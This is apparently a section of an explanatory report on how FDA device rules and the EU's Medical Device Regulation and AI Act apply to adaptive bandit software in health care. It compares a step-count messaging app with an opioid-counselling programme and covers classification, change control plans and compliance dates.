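Software is generally a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. Congress has excluded software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to any disease. Under general wellness guidance it revised in January 2026, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also does not intend to enforce the device rules against low-risk products whose makers claim that a healthy habit may help people reduce the risk of a chronic disease or live well with one, if the link between the habit and the disease is well accepted.

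Another exclusion covers some decision support for health professionals. The software must work from medical information, without analysing medical images or signals, and the professional must be able to independently review the basis for its recommendations. Software that advises patients directly doesn't qualify. In its January 2026 guidance on decision support, the FDA relaxed its approach to software that gives a single recommendation, provided only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. This change rarely helps a bandit, which is useful only when several options are acceptable. A ranked list for a counsellor fits the exclusion better, but the counsellor would need to see when an option ranks first only because of its uncertainty bonus.

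If a bandit is a medical device, constant updating is a problem because significant changes to a device normally need a new FDA review. A law passed in 2022 lets makers seek advance approval for changes through a predetermined change control plan, and the FDA issued final guidance on such plans for AI in December 2024. In the plan, the maker describes the intended changes, how it will make and test them, and their risks. The plan can cover automatic updates and updates that differ between sites, but the device must keep its intended use.

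For LinUCB, a plan could fix the update formula, $\alpha$ and the list of options, and set a test that new weights must pass before release. The PEARL team did a similar check each week, testing the new model on data held back from training, but a test of predicted step counts would not detect injuries.

These rules mainly concern products on the market. A trial of a device that poses no significant risk generally needs approval from an ethics board but not from the FDA.

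### The law in the European Union

Whether the EU's Medical Device Regulation covers a piece of software also depends on the maker's intended purpose, and software for lifestyle and well-being is excluded. Under Rule 11, software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is at least class IIa, which requires assessment by an outside body. The class rises to IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in health, and to III if they could cause death or irreversible harm. Software outside these categories is mostly class I, which the maker can usually assess itself. The European Commission proposed changes to these classes in December 2025.

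Under the AI Act, AI that is itself a medical device counts as high-risk if the device rules require an outside assessment. The Act requires such systems to keep logs and to let a person interrupt them. If a system keeps learning, its maker must also limit feedback loops, in which biased outputs distort the data it learns from later. Changes that the maker specified at the first assessment do not require a new one.

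An amendment to the Act postponed these duties, as the National Law Review reported in July 2026. They will apply to AI in medical devices and other regulated products from 2 August 2028, and to a separate list of high-risk uses from 2 December 2027. In the meantime, the device rules still apply, including the duty to report serious incidents.

### Two cases

The table gives the most likely classification of two products, one that chooses step-count messages for the general public and one that chooses the intensity of counselling for people who misuse opioids.

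| | Step-count messages | Opioid counselling |
|---|---|---|
| FDA | Wellness product | Probably a device |
| EU device rules | Not a device | Probably a device, class IIa or higher |
| EU AI Act | Not high-risk | Probably high-risk |

The first case is less clear if the app is for heart patients, as HeartSteps is. A maker who says walking can help people live well with heart disease may stay within the FDA's wellness policy, but one who promises fewer heart attacks probably does not. In the EU, an app meant to prevent further heart attacks would probably be a medical device. Its class would depend on whether a prompt to walk counts as information for a treatment decision, even though only the patient acts on it.

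Neither the EU nor the United States has a separate regulatory category for software that explores. Adding interval workouts to a fitness app would put some users at greater risk, but the app could still be a lifestyle product under EU law. In the United States, it might no longer count as low-risk, but there is no clear threshold for when exploration would change that status.

The second case has a US precedent. In 2018 the FDA cleared reSET-O, a prescription app for people in treatment for opioid use disorder, as a medical device. PowerED differed in that it excluded people with moderate or severe opioid use disorder and mostly chose how much contact each patient got. US law also excludes administrative software, so a maker might argue that such software only schedules staff. That argument looks weak when the software uses patients' symptoms to choose their sessions and delivers some of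 those sessions itself as recordings.

The EU class of a counselling programme is also uncertain. Giving a recording to someone who needs a counsellor could contribute to a fatal overdose, which points to class III. The maker could argue for a lower class because patients keep their usual care and the programme only adds to it. The date when the AI Act's duties begin is unclear too. They begin in August 2028 for medical devices, but in December 2027 for a list of uses that includes systems public authorities use to grant or reduce essential services, including health care. The earlier date might apply if a public health service used the bandit to replace counsellors' calls with recordings.
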